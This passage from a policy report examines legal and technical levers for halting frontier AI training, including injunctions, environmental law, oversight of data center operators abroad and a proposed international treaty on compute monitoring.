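A federal injunction binds the company in the lawsuit, its agents and others who knowingly help it disobey. So an order against OpenAI wouldn't automatically require Oracle to turn off the servers, but Oracle could be held in contempt if it knowingly helped OpenAI disobey. The judge would also have to describe precisely what must stop. Rhodium lost its injunction at Rockdale because the wording was too vague, and an order to "stop the dangerous training run" might well fail for the same reason.

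A government can use environmental law to stop polluting equipment. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to restrain a polluter immediately if the pollution seriously endangers public health. If there isn't time to go to court, the agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days. An order against Abilene's gas plant would stop OpenAI's computers only if the grid couldn't supply enough power for the campus. A similar order could shut down Microsoft's buildings next door, because they won't use the grid.

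### American companies run many of the data centers abroad

A government's authority over its own companies matters most when their computers are in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often that happens from a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States.

In 2024, the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries by asking an AI search tool the same question for each country and checking the results by hand. They found existing or planned projects worth a total of $360 billion in 123 countries. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so they used investment as a rough substitute.

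| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies run about 53 percent of the projects by investment. That figure appears to count Chinese companies as foreign even inside China. Without those projects, the foreign share is about 49 percent, nearly all of it American.

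The study then estimates how much of the world's computing the US government could claim authority over. About 54 percent of it is on American soil, according to an industry estimate, and American companies run 48 percent of the rest:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

This estimate could easily be off by 10 points or more. American operators accounted for about three-quarters of the investment in projects whose operator the researchers could identify. If the same were true of the projects with no known operator, the total would rise to about 88 percent. But China publishes little about its data centers, and counting them fully would lower the figure.

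"Operator" also has a looser meaning in the study than it does at Abilene. It covers companies that run a data center's operations as well as those that sell cloud services, so it includes both Amazon and Equinix, which mostly provides space and power for other companies' servers. A company like Equinix could cut off a building but couldn't necessarily suspend one customer's job. The study's data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Stargate announcement and much of the current construction boom.

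Richardson and colleagues argue that operators may be the US government's second most far-reaching lever over AI abroad, after export controls on chips. Export controls mainly affect chips that a country hasn't received yet, while an operator can act on chips already running. The November rule may strengthen this lever. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many shipments to companies headquartered in the US, so American operators will find it easier to expand there.

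A host country may order an American operator to ignore orders from Washington, and Richardson and colleagues expect that governments will have to negotiate such conflicts. The United States and China already have laws that make their companies hand over data held abroad, but those laws cover access to information and don't give either government a general power to stop a customer's computing.

In a conflict, the government that wanted to stop the servers would have the advantage. Staff in the United States could shut down servers in Malaysia remotely, and Malaysian officials could cut the power on site. Neither government alone could keep the servers running. A country that builds a data center to become independent may therefore still depend on a foreign company's home government.

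### The case for regulating through operators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for this approach. It proposes that compute providers, roughly the companies called operators here, should secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers claim about their computing and act against those who break the rules. There are far fewer large operators than AI developers, and the operators already have much of the information they would need because they meter customers' use for billing.

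In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Biden left office. California's legislature went further that year by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

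Congress has used cloud companies to stop a service. A 2024 law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to support TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The threat of penalties against suppliers, including TikTok's host Oracle, was then enough to take the app offline without the government shutting down any servers itself. TikTok returned in less than a day, after President-elect Trump promised not to punish the suppliers. But the law covers only apps controlled by foreign adversaries, so it couldn't be used against an American lab.

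The most common objection is that operators see too little of what their customers do. A lab that rents whole machines can run its own software on them, and its contract will normally bar the operator from inspecting its models and data. Heim and colleagues reply that an operator can learn two useful things without inspecting them: how much computing a customer has used, and probably whether it was training a model or serving one.

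This works fairly well for a training run at one site but less well for a lab's total computing, because labs such as Anthropic spread work over several suppliers. No supplier could add up the total alone, so they would have to share records or report to the same regulator. An operator also can't tell from chip counts and hours whether a model is dangerous.

Split ownership can also make it unclear which company a law covers. At Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack rents TeraWulf's buildings and runs the equipment for Anthropic, Anthropic may lease the chips from a financing company. If so, no company there would be selling Anthropic cloud computing in the usual sense. A law that put duties on "cloud providers" might miss the whole campus, and a vaguer law might let each company assume that another was responsible. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by putting the duty on whoever can shut down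 the servers remotely.

An operator's own interests could also affect whether it reports a customer. Oracle would be reluctant to report a customer as important as OpenAI, while SpaceX might be too eager to report Anthropic because the two compete. When SpaceX, Google or Meta trains models on its own chips, the operator and the lab are the same company, so a government has no independent intermediary to regulate.

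The operator approach is still the most practical for rules about who may rent chips, because operators know their customers. The June letter is a better guide for an order to withdraw a particular model, since the lab can act faster and more precisely than operators can. Operators would matter most if the lab refused.

### A proposal to monitor every large site

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, want governments to develop the ability to halt frontier AI on demand before they need to use it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". They argue that even people who disagree about the danger should want this ability.

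*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a treaty led by the United States and China could work. Countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips in those sites, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips could replace some inspections.

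The treaty would control where the chips are and what they do, and doesn't seem to depend on who owns them. Oracle could presumably keep its servers at Abilene and OpenAI could keep using its existing models, with inspectors on site. New training would face two limits, measured by the total number of calculations in a training run:

- above 10²², the lab would need approval and monitoring;
- above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

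Rough arithmetic shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit, while the whole Abilene campus, with the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s, would need about 41 minutes.

Sixteen chips could exceed the lower limit in about 18 days, so some smaller training runs could go undetected. But a campus as large as Abilene would be easy to find and would clearly have to be a monitored site.

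This proposal addresses two weaknesses of existing powers. Officials wouldn't have to trust the lab's word that it had stopped, because inspectors could check the chips. If enough countries joined, a lab also couldn't easily move a banned training run abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

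A treaty would carry serious risks. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these risks because they think uncontrolled development is more dangerous, but they acknowledge that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny would have little reason to support one.

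Better algorithms would also weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years one H100 could do more than 16 H100s could when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal to enforce, because a researcher can work on an algorithm without going near an AI campus.
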